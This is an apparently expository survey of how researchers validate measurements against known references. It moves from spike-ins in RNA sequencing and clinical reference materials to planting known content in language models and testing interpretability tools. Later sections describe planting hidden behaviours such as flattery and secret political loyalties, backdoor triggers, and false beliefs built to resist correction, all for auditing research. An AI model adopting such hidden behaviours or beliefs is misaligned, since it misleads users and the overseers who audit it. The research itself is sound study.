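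Critics of normalising with such spikes objected that laboratories may not add the same amount to every sample, and that the procedure may capture synthetic transcripts more or less efficiently than natural ones. Lun, Calero-Nieto and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization for analyses of single-cell RNA sequencing*, tested both objections using 96-well plates with a single broken-open mouse cell in each well. They used two sets of spikes, ERCC and SIRV. They added ERCC and then SIRV to a third of the wells, reversed the order in another third, and added a premixed combination of the two to the rest.

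For each well they calculated the logarithm, to base 2, of the ERCC count divided by the SIRV count. Anything that affected both sets equally, such as poor capture throughout the well, cancelled out. Let v be the variance that comes from pipetting one set, n the variance from random noise in sequencing, and f the variance from differences in how well the two sets are captured. Then

variance with separate addition = 2v + n + f
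variance with premixed addition = n + f,

and half the difference between them is v.

Across four plates, Lun and colleagues found no significant difference between the two variances, so uneven pipetting contributed little. The premixed variance, which was between 0.010 and 0.015, also puts an upper limit on f. Simulations suggested that much of this variance was sequencing noise. A variance of 0.015 is a standard deviation of about 0.12 on the log scale, or an error of 8% or 9% in a cell's scaling factor. The scaling itself typically changed counts by 30% or more. When the researchers added errors of a realistic size to existing data sets, the list of genes that differed significantly between groups of cells changed by less than 5%. They concluded that the spikes were reliable enough for routine use.

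This convincingly answers the objection about uneven amounts, at least for laboratories that pipette in a similar way. It is less convincing about capture, because both sets of spikes were synthetic and could share a property that natural RNA lacks. Lun and colleagues expect synthetic and natural RNA to differ more than their two sets did. They considered using RNA from another organism's cells as one of the sets, but decided it would be too hard to use the same pool reproducibly across batches.

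Their conclusion also applies only to comparisons between cells. Suppose two cells each contain 1,000 molecules of natural RNA and receive 100 spike molecules. If the procedure captures 10% of the natural RNA and 20% of the spikes, the laboratory counts 100 natural molecules and 20 spikes in each cell. It correctly concludes that the cells contain equal amounts, because the mismatch is the same in both. But if it uses the spikes to estimate the number of natural molecules in each cell, it gets 100 × 100/20 = 500, which is half the true number. If the procedure had captured only 10% of the spikes in one cell, that cell would wrongly appear to contain twice as much RNA as the other.

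These spikes also cannot show how much RNA stayed inside a cell that didn't break open properly. As Quinn and colleagues point out, laboratories add them to the liquid that breaks the cell open, so they are never inside it. In samples of many cells, the spikes can also miss a change in the total RNA per cell. Suppose a treatment doubles all the RNA in every cell, and the laboratory takes the same weight of RNA from treated and untreated samples before adding the same spike. The results will not show the doubling, because the laboratory made the amounts of RNA equal before it added the spike.

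### Counting the spikes themselves

Many protocols attach a random tag to each RNA molecule before copying it, so that a laboratory can count different tags instead of copies. Ziegenhain, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *Molecular spikes*, made spikes that each carry their own random 18-letter sequence. By counting the different sequences among the reads, the laboratory can tell how many spike molecules it sequenced, regardless of how many it added. It can then compare this number with the number of tags, which should be the same.

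The two numbers agreed closely for an established protocol called Smart-seq3 but disagreed for tSCRB-seq, which other researchers had reported to be much more sensitive. Ziegenhain and colleagues found that leftover primers, the short pieces of DNA that start the copying, kept attaching new tags as the copying went on. Nearly every additional read therefore looked like a new molecule, so they call the reported improvement "completely artificial".

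They also made a larger set of 264 spikes and used it to measure recovery. In wells without cells, they detected an average of 33,378 of the estimated 49,125 spike molecules added, or 68%. This figure depends on accurate dilution and pipetting, because molecules that the procedure never captured can't be counted from their built-in sequences. It also measures the recovery of a synthetic molecule, so it applies to natural RNA only if R(rep) is close to 1.

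Ziegenhain and colleagues used the spikes to estimate the total messenger RNA in each of 151 human cells. The rank correlation with cell diameter was 0.83 for these estimates and 0.34 for the uncorrected counts. This evidence from natural material supports using the spikes to compare cells, but it doesn't validate the absolute amounts, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

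Even a good spike gives a poor estimate if the laboratory reads too little of it. This often happens with nascent RNA, which a cell is still making. Many laboratories capture it by letting the cell's copying machinery run on with marked building blocks. Finished ERCC transcripts cannot join this reaction, so laboratories add whole nuclei from another species, such as the fruit fly. Maas and Dowell (2024), in *Internal and external normalization of nascent RNA sequencing run-on experiments*, reanalysed 180 published samples of human cells with fruit fly spikes. The scaling factors were generally more certain when the reads covered the fly's transcripts at least ten times, but most samples had less coverage than that.

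Maas and Dowell compared the spikes with a natural reference, the far ends of very long genes. The copying machinery moves along a gene at up to about 3,000 letters a minute, so for the first hour after a treatment, anything beyond the first 180,000 letters should be unchanged. In samples from that hour, the two methods generally agreed, even when coverage was low. Spikes with low coverage were therefore uncertain but not necessarily wrong. A harder problem is that the reaction may not work equally well in fly and human nuclei, and Maas and Dowell know of no reliable way to check this.

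### Commutability

Clinical laboratories need materials that show whether different instruments give the same results. Patients' samples would be ideal, but they can be scarce, so laboratories often use freeze-dried serum, animal tissue or virus grown in culture. A material is commutable if instruments respond to it as they do to patients' samples with the same amount of the substance being measured. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) stress in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* that a material may be commutable for one pair of methods but not for another.

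Suppose two glucose meters agree on every patient, but one reads 5 units for a control material and the other reads 6. Anyone who trusted the control would think the second meter reads 20% too high. If its manufacturer then multiplied all its results by 5/6, every patient's result would be about 17% too low.

To test for commutability, a laboratory measures the material and a set of patient samples with two methods. Let D(p) be the average difference between the methods for the patient samples and D(m) the difference for the material. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) compares D(m) − D(p), including its uncertainty, to a limit set in advance. The material is commutable if the whole uncertainty range is within the limit and non-commutable if the whole range is outside it. If the range crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive.

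*Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* reports this test for five bedside glucose instruments, each compared with a laboratory analyser. Commercial control materials and pooled human serum were either non-commutable or gave inconclusive results on all five. Whole blood prepared by the researchers was commutable on three or four of the instruments at each of the three concentrations tested.

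Better materials can be hard to obtain. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* explains that patients cannot supply enough cytomegalovirus, so both the international standard and the commercial materials contain virus grown in culture. The standard and one of the commercial materials showed a matrix effect in whole blood. Laboratories do not routinely check for commutability. *Standardization in laboratory medicine*, which covers comparison programmes in Spain, includes a list of reference materials, seven entries of which are for materials made from serum or tissue. One entry is marked commutable and two are marked non-commutable. Nobody had shown whether the other four were commutable.

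### What laboratories do about it

Laboratories still use spikes, but they try to add them as early as possible. Fly nuclei used as a spike, for example, go through the run-on reaction, which ERCC transcripts would skip because they are already complete. Laboratories can't always add a spike early enough, such as when the natural substance has been in a field for 49 years.

Laboratories make the spike as similar to the natural substance as they can, for example by using an isotope-labelled copy of a drug or whole blood in place of serum. But greater similarity often makes the amount less certain. A laboratory can add a fixed number of fly nuclei without knowing how much RNA each will produce. Even if it knows how much DDT a farmer once applied, it may not know how much has since broken down.

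Because a spike can behave differently from the natural substance, laboratories also check their spikes against natural samples. They can put an exact, inexpensive spike in every run and use fewer natural samples to find out how far to trust it. For R(rep), these samples need a value from an independent method, because measuring again with the same method can repeat the error.

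## How is something known planted in a model, and how is the plant checked?

Researchers who plant something in a model usually control only the training data, so they have to measure afterwards how much of it the model learned. The six main methods of planting are listed here, roughly in order of how much researchers know afterwards about what is in the model.

| Route | What goes in | What researchers know exactly |
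|---|---|---|
| Writing the weights | A program | Each step of the computation and where in the network it happens |
| Training to a specified mechanism | A program, and a map from its steps to parts of the network | Which part carries out each step, for inputs like those in training |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Examples of the behaviour | The intended behaviour and the examples |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic documents | Documents that describe a fact or behaviour as real | The claim and the documents |
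| Marking data with a trigger | Examples that pair a trigger with an unusual response | The trigger, the response and the number of marked examples |
| Inserting texts into pretraining | Chosen texts among the ordinary data | The texts, how often they appeared and when |

### Writing the weights from a program

Language models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which do calculations at each position separately. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of its programs computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

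Tracr first converts the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take. It turns each operation on single positions into an MLP block and each operation that combines positions into an attention block. Then it assigns the blocks to layers, reserves separate dimensions of the network's activations for each variable, and fills in the weights. Each variable therefore has a known location. The compiled network for the "x" program has 14 dimensions: twelve hold the input, one records whether the current letter is an "x", and one holds the fraction.

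In 2026 language models began to write weights themselves. Researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written, in a single reply and without tools, a network of 20,486 weights that plays a version of the game Breakout. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result and checked how such a network works. They gave its weights to two models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate them into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both also matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights, in which some units predict where the ball will land and others move the paddle there.

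In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. With Opus 5.5 as the agent, every network was 100% accurate on 2,000 new examples. A fresh session of the agent then rebuilt each network from a description of at most 200 words, again with perfect accuracy. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that the description captured the mechanism, since the agent could have solved the task another way. The network sizes are more convincing, because the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks built without the description.

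### Training a network to follow a mechanism

Networks with hand-set weights look quite unlike trained ones. For example, most weights in a compiled network are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train a network in the usual way but also require it to compute its answers in specified steps. They assign each step of a program to a part of the network and enforce the assignment with interchange interventions.

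Suppose the program adds three numbers by computing S = a + b and then S + c. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, S is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, S is 9. The researchers run the network on the first set of inputs, but replace the activations of the part assigned to S with those from the second set. The answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12 if that part carries a + b, and training penalises any other answer.

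An earlier version of the method tested only the assigned parts of the network, so it could miss effects from the other parts. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the unit assigned to this does so, but one unassigned unit adds x and another subtracts it. The assigned unit passes every test, although both unassigned units affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of unassigned parts and penalise any change in the output. They trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of test every time on validation data. This guarantee covers only inputs like those used in training, and unassigned parts can still add a constant to the output.

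### Planting through the training data

In the other four routes, researchers control only what the model sees during training. For demonstrations, they collect inputs paired with the responses they want. Zhong and colleagues trained models to follow hidden decision trees, using 100,000 examples for each model. They phrased the examples in about 1,000 different ways and tested the models on a format not used in training, so that a model could not pass by relying on the wording.

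In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 language models to test auditing tools. They trained some models by transcript distillation, in which they instructed another model to show the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, mixed in 3,000 ordinary ones, and fine-tuned the target model on the replies. They trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the target had shown the behaviour. At this stage, these models were trained only on descriptions of the behaviour, yet they went on to show it.

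Synthetic documents can also plant a false fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model uses this description to propose types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. The variety is important because models trained on paraphrases of the description instead could still answer direct questions about the fact but were worse at using it elsewhere.

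To plant a backdoor, researchers add a trigger, such as an odd phrase, to some training examples and change the responses in those examples. They know which trigger they used, but not whether similar phrases will also produce the changed behaviour. A test can separately score whether a tool identifies the poisoned model, finds the trigger and describes the behaviour. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to find a poisoned small language model by reading its weights. It identified a model poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs and a model poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, but never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

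Inserting texts into the pretraining data is the closest of these methods to how models acquire most of their knowledge. It is also expensive, particularly with a proper control, which requires a second pretraining run without the texts. Hubble, a family of language models for studying memorisation, includes pairs of models trained with and without the inserted texts.

### Known behaviour and known mechanism

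Only the first two routes specify the model's mechanism. The other four specify at most its behavior and leave the mechanism open, as ordinary training did for the network that learned modular addition.

This limits which claims a plant can test. If a tool reports that a certain neuron stores a threshold from one of Zhong and colleagues' decision trees, researchers cannot use the tree to check the report, because the model may not store thresholds at all. They can use the tree to check a report that the decision depends on three of the ten input fields, because that is a claim about behaviour, which they can confirm by changing the fields one at a time. Testing claims about what each component does requires a network from one of the first two routes.

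Specifying the mechanism in advance makes a network less realistic. In the hand-written Breakout network that Goworek and colleagues examined, about 4% of the weights are non-zero, and their median size is 10. A network trained on the game uses nearly all its weights, with a median size of 0.08. Goworek and colleagues think models could write more varied and realistic test cases than compilers do, but say nobody has yet established how relevant these cases are to ordinary trained networks.

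### What to check before using a plant

Researchers need to check that the planted mechanism is present, because specifying it does not guarantee that the trained network will contain it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used Gupta and colleagues' procedure to train networks for 30 further programs. On new inputs, 21 of the networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. Without this check, a tool would have been marked down for failing to find mechanisms that did not exist.

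The check usually needs to measure how strong a planted behaviour is, not just whether it is present, because a behaviour that appears in 90% of relevant conversations is easier to find than one that appears in 10%. Sheshadri and colleagues measure strength by testing each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. A second model scores each response from 0 to 10, and the strength is the share of responses that score at least 5. The strength of a planted fact depends on how many documents about it the model is trained on. Slocum and colleagues trained models on between 500 and 40,000 documents and found that a fact typically took hold between 2,000 and 10,000.

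These figures mean little without the same measurement on the untreated model. Sheshadri and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter target models all showed their planted behaviours more often than the model they started from. Slocum and colleagues planted false claims about events after the model's training data ended. They chose surprising events, so the untreated model already assigned a high probability to the false versions, in which the events never happened. A high score on these claims therefore partly reflects the model's prior.

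A planted fact should also affect the model's answers only when it is relevant. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had produced strong trial results and won unanimous approval. The model then brought up the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Even on ordinary web text, the difference between a model's activations before and after this kind of training carried information about the planted fact. A tool could find such a plant and still be bad at finding knowledge that a model uses only when it is relevant.

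Slocum and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and by starting every synthetic document with a tag that the model was not trained to predict. The model learned to produce the planted material after the tag and mentioned it less elsewhere, though still somewhat more than the untreated model did. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs still often revealed the planted fact, probably because the synthetic documents used words such as "unexpected" far more often than web text does. Researchers who plant facts for auditing tests should try simple questions like this first.

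### Canaries and exposure

An early way to measure the strength of a plant came from privacy research. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, wanted to know whether a model trained on private text would memorise a secret that appeared only a few times. They inserted random secrets of their own, called canaries, into the training data. One was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". After training, they ranked all the numbers they could have inserted by how probable the model found them. If R is the set of candidates, |R| its size and rank the canary's position in the list, then

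exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank).

The inserted number ranked first among the 10⁹ nine-digit candidates, which include those that begin with zero. Its exposure was therefore log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 29.9, the highest possible value. At rank 1,000 its exposure would have been 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9, and halfway down the list it would have been 1.

The formula compares the number of guesses needed to find the secret with and without the model's help. Guessing at random takes about |R|/2 guesses on average, and working down the model's ranked list takes as many as the canary's rank. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second is log₂|R| − log₂(rank) − 1, and Carlini and colleagues drop the constant −1.

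Random numbers that were never inserted provide a baseline for exposure. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere in the list, so the median exposure is 1, and the chance of an exposure of k or more is about 2⁻ᵏ. An exposure of 10 would occur by chance about once in 1,000 numbers. But a high exposure does not mean that the model will output the secret. In the example, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2.

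The same number of insertions can produce very different exposures in different models. A small translation model fully memorised a canary after four insertions. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which they trained on a billion word sequences. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which means it ranked in about the top thousandth of the candidates.

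Researchers have since extended canaries beyond text. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies exposure to models that predict people's movements. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) inserts random DNA sequences 1, 5, 10 or 20 times and checks whether someone inspecting the data could pick them out. Apart from length, the features it tested did no better than chance. But the canaries were 64 letters long and the ordinary sequences 256, so a simple length filter would have removed every canary.

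Much of the work on canary design concerns how unusual a canary should be. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* that a canary unlike the rest of the data gives a stronger signal and so a better estimate of the worst case. But if it is too strange, the model may not learn it during light fine-tuning, and it is less informative about ordinary records. They generate canaries with a language model set to choose less likely words than usual, so the text is odd but mostly grammatical. They insert 3,000 of these and hold back another 3,000 from the same source as a control. Under light fine-tuning, these canaries gave stronger signals than earlier designs.

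Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, show how much a reading depends on the details. In one experiment they fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to classify bank customers' questions, and added canaries whose correct response included a random four-digit code. With 10,000 candidates, the highest possible exposure is 13.29. They always hid the code when measuring exposure, and found that three choices made during training had large effects:

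- If the code was missing from the training input, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. If the input contained the code, exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64, because the model learned to copy the code instead of memorising it.
- Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries in the run appeared four times. When the run also included canaries with more repetitions, the figure was 13.29.
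- Eight appearances in the first fifth of training gave 3.68, and eight in the last fifth gave 13.29. When the researchers made the updates to the weights smaller as training went on, the order reversed, with 8.76 for early appearances and 1.32 for late ones.

The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a plant, so researchers have to measure that strength in the model they intend to use.

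### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Exposure measures whether a model has memorised a string of text, but someone who knows a fact can also use it and defend it. Slocum and colleagues call a planted fact deeply believed to the extent that it behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

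The study compared prompting, mechanistic editing, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents as ways to plant a fact. For prompting, the researchers wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and kept the most effective. For mechanistic editing, they altered selected weights to replace one association with another, such as a baking temperature of 350°F with one of 450°F.

The first tests measured generality, meaning whether a model used the planted fact when the prompt didn't mention it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, except on the most absurd facts in the practical tasks. Mechanistic editing did poorly, often planting one consequence of a fact without the others.

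To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues then told the models that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, and edited models also failed under pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. Absurd facts again held up less well. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text, so using only one type of question would have given a misleading picture of how well the fact had been planted.

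*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods, training models on synthetic documents with the relevant fact stated in the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but in long arguments the models still abandoned the planted facts more easily than models trained on synthetic documents alone.

**Internal resemblance.** For the last tests, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones and applied it to the planted facts. The probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the claim had been planted by prompting or with synthetic documents. Since prompted models had readily abandoned their planted facts, passing this test is not strong evidence of belief.

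A stricter test used 20 false and 20 true facts planted in a smaller model, plus 20 facts that had not been planted. The researchers trained probes specifically to tell the planted falsehoods from true statements, holding out one fact at a time for testing. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones planted with synthetic documents: all the events set after the end of the model's training data and three of the five set before it.

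A probe can separate planted facts from real ones without detecting disbelief. Using a sparse autoencoder, Slocum and colleagues found that one of their probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. They suspect it was using the same words of surprise that had made the planted facts easy to find by asking.

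## Do interpretability tools recover mechanisms and features that are fully known?

Tools for finding mechanisms usually recover most of a known mechanism in a small network. Sparse autoencoders do worse, and many designs miss most of the features when given artificial activations built from known features.

### Finding circuits in compiled networks

A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that carries out a particular task. Tracr compiles programs into transformers whose circuits are known exactly.

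Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A three-line program tracks the fraction of "x" letters in the input. For the input "xacx", the first line marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks at the selected positions. In the compiled network, the first MLP layer carries out the first line and the second attention layer carries out the other two. The other attention and MLP layers do nothing, so a good circuit-finding tool should leave them out.

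A sorting program takes more steps. Given 3, 1, 2, it counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0, 1. These counts are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, starting from zero, and a second attention layer moves each number to its position.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make networks compiled from programs more realistic by squeezing their activations into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. The compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was only about 0.8. The compressed network apparently stored each place in the list as a single number, whereas the compiled version used a separate dimension for each possible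 place. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked.

Circuit-finding methods give each connection, or edge, a score. These scores are commonly evaluated by edge AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. If two true edges score 0.9 and 0.5, and three false edges score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true edge scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5. Even when the AUROC is high, many false edges can rank near the top. In a network with 1,000 edges, 10 of them in the circuit, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the average true edge has about 50 false ones ranked above it.

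The ACDC method tests edges one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the output. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off unneeded components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Gupta and colleagues report that early comparisons, some on Tracr networks, found no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

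### Circuits in more natural networks

Compiled networks may be too easy to interpret. Ordinary networks are thought to use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions in overlapping directions. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, so each one can be read separately from the activations. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to translate compiled weights back into programs. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals.

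Lindner and colleagues regard a pass on a compiled network as a "minimum bar". They also point out that a method could fail on Tracr and still be useful if it depends on something that real networks have and compiled ones lack.

Gupta and colleagues built the InterpBench collection by training networks to follow a specified circuit, aiming to make them closer to ordinary networks. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary networks. To check whether a tool would give similar results on both, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled, InterpBench and ordinary networks for 11 tasks, disabled everything that ACDC had rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. The InterpBench results tracked those of the ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' results did.

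On 16 of these networks, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which the earlier comparisons had not shown. Plain EAP did poorly, but EAP with integrated gradients, a variant that averages gradients over several points, did not differ significantly from ACDC.

How the networks were made may partly explain the ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every check. Subnetwork probing and plain EAP both rely on gradients, so the host network may be weakening the signal that these two methods measure.

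Later results on ordinary models fit this suspicion. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on four ordinary language models and on one trained to contain a known circuit. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so for these the benchmark measures faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces by itself. If m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one,

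faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)],

where "nothing" is the model with every component disabled. If the three preferences are 4 for the circuit, 1 for nothing and 5 for the full model, the faithfulness is 3/4. Methods that use gradients to attribute effects and methods that learn masks did best. Plain EAP and subnetwork probing belong to these two families. The comparison is loose, because faithfulness and edge AUROC measure different things.

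EAP with integrated gradients has done well on both kinds of test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a version of it has the best average performance on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well in a competition on the same benchmark.

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers have to disable the rest of the network by setting activations to zero, to an average or to values from another input. *CircuitKIT* (2026) points out that this choice can even reverse the ranking of methods. Researchers avoid this problem when the circuit is known, because they can compare edges directly. But how well the circuit is known depends on how well training enforced it. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero in their own networks, parts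 outside the circuit affected the output. They think this might mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, though zeroing is also considered unreliable.

The highest scores on known circuits are now around 0.95. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trained a graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, on the known circuits of some InterpBench-style networks and tested it on 16 others. Its median edge AUROC was 0.946, and the middle half of the cases fell between 0.841 and 0.980. A method fitted to each network separately reached 0.950. A tool trained on such networks could learn quirks of how they are made, and the paper limits its conclusions to this setting.

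Nearly all of these benchmarks test whether a method can locate a circuit. Once it is located, someone still has to work out what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents the first benchmark, built on InterpBench, for AI agents that attempt this. InterpBench's networks are tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues chose not to test sparse autoencoders on them because the networks contain too few features.

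### Sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations

To test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can generate the activations themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features, f₁ to f₃₂₀₀. They built each activation x as

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀.

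Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is its strength. In the simpler setting, every feature was active with a probability of 0.00625, so on average 20 were active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, the units that are supposed to correspond to features, with a target of 20 active at a time. These numbers matched the true number of features and the average number active at once, which nobody could arrange for a real model.

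Researchers usually judge an SAE partly by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of its squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. Korznikov and colleagues also counted how many true features had a latent whose direction matched theirs with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The test covered four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per input across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains smaller SAEs nested inside a larger one, so the first latents have to reconstruct the input without the rest.

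The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders explained between 67% and 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 planted features. BatchTopK found 3, while TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents left less room for alternative solutions.

In the second setting, some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real models. The rarest were active in about one in 300,000 samples and the most common in about one in 16. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them common ones.

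An SAE can reconstruct well without finding the features because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions offer many ways to build nearly the same activation. TopK solved the first version of the problem despite this crowding, so the data don't explain why the other three designs failed on it. It is less clear why every design failed on the second version; the rarest features may have appeared too seldom for any SAE to learn.

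Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simplified SAE is guaranteed to recover features fully as they become extremely sparse, but not in general. Suppose, as in their example, that three features share two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8), or (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that has learned all three directions perfectly still outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first and the third appears inactive. If only one feature is active at a time, nothing cancels and the SAE gets every strength right. Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found SAEs with the wrong directions, so a good test should measure both directions and strengths.

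### Random baselines on real models

On a real model nobody can count the recovered features, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores could at least distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. The random versions are a kind of null model. Each SAE has an encoder, which decides which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds their directions. The researchers made three versions:

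- Frozen decoder: the directions stay random, and the rest of the SAE learns.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each latent responds to, while the thresholds and the directions are learned.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on activations from two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent can identify a concept, such as a language or a profession, with 0.5 expected from guessing. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

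| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The latents of the partly random SAEs could also look meaningful. In one test, a language model described what activated a latent, and a second model used the description to predict which passages would activate it. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88.

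Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs. Across all their tests, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The closest baseline also differs by score. In the table, it is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing.

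The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, so some of its success could come from learning. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. Raising the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a feature, lowered the editing score modestly, from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. With completely frozen directions, the editing score fell to 0.55.

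A probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found real concepts if random directions score 0.69. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

### SynthSAEBench

Real features are not independent, unlike those in the first synthetic tests. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger and more structured set of synthetic activations, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. Each activation is again a sum of known directions, plus a constant, but some features tend to appear together, and 10,880 features belong to hierarchies. For example, a "golden retriever" feature could be active only when its parent, "dog", is active, and never at the same time as another breed. The standard test uses SAEs with only 4,096 latents because researchers believe that real models also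 have more features than any SAE has latents.

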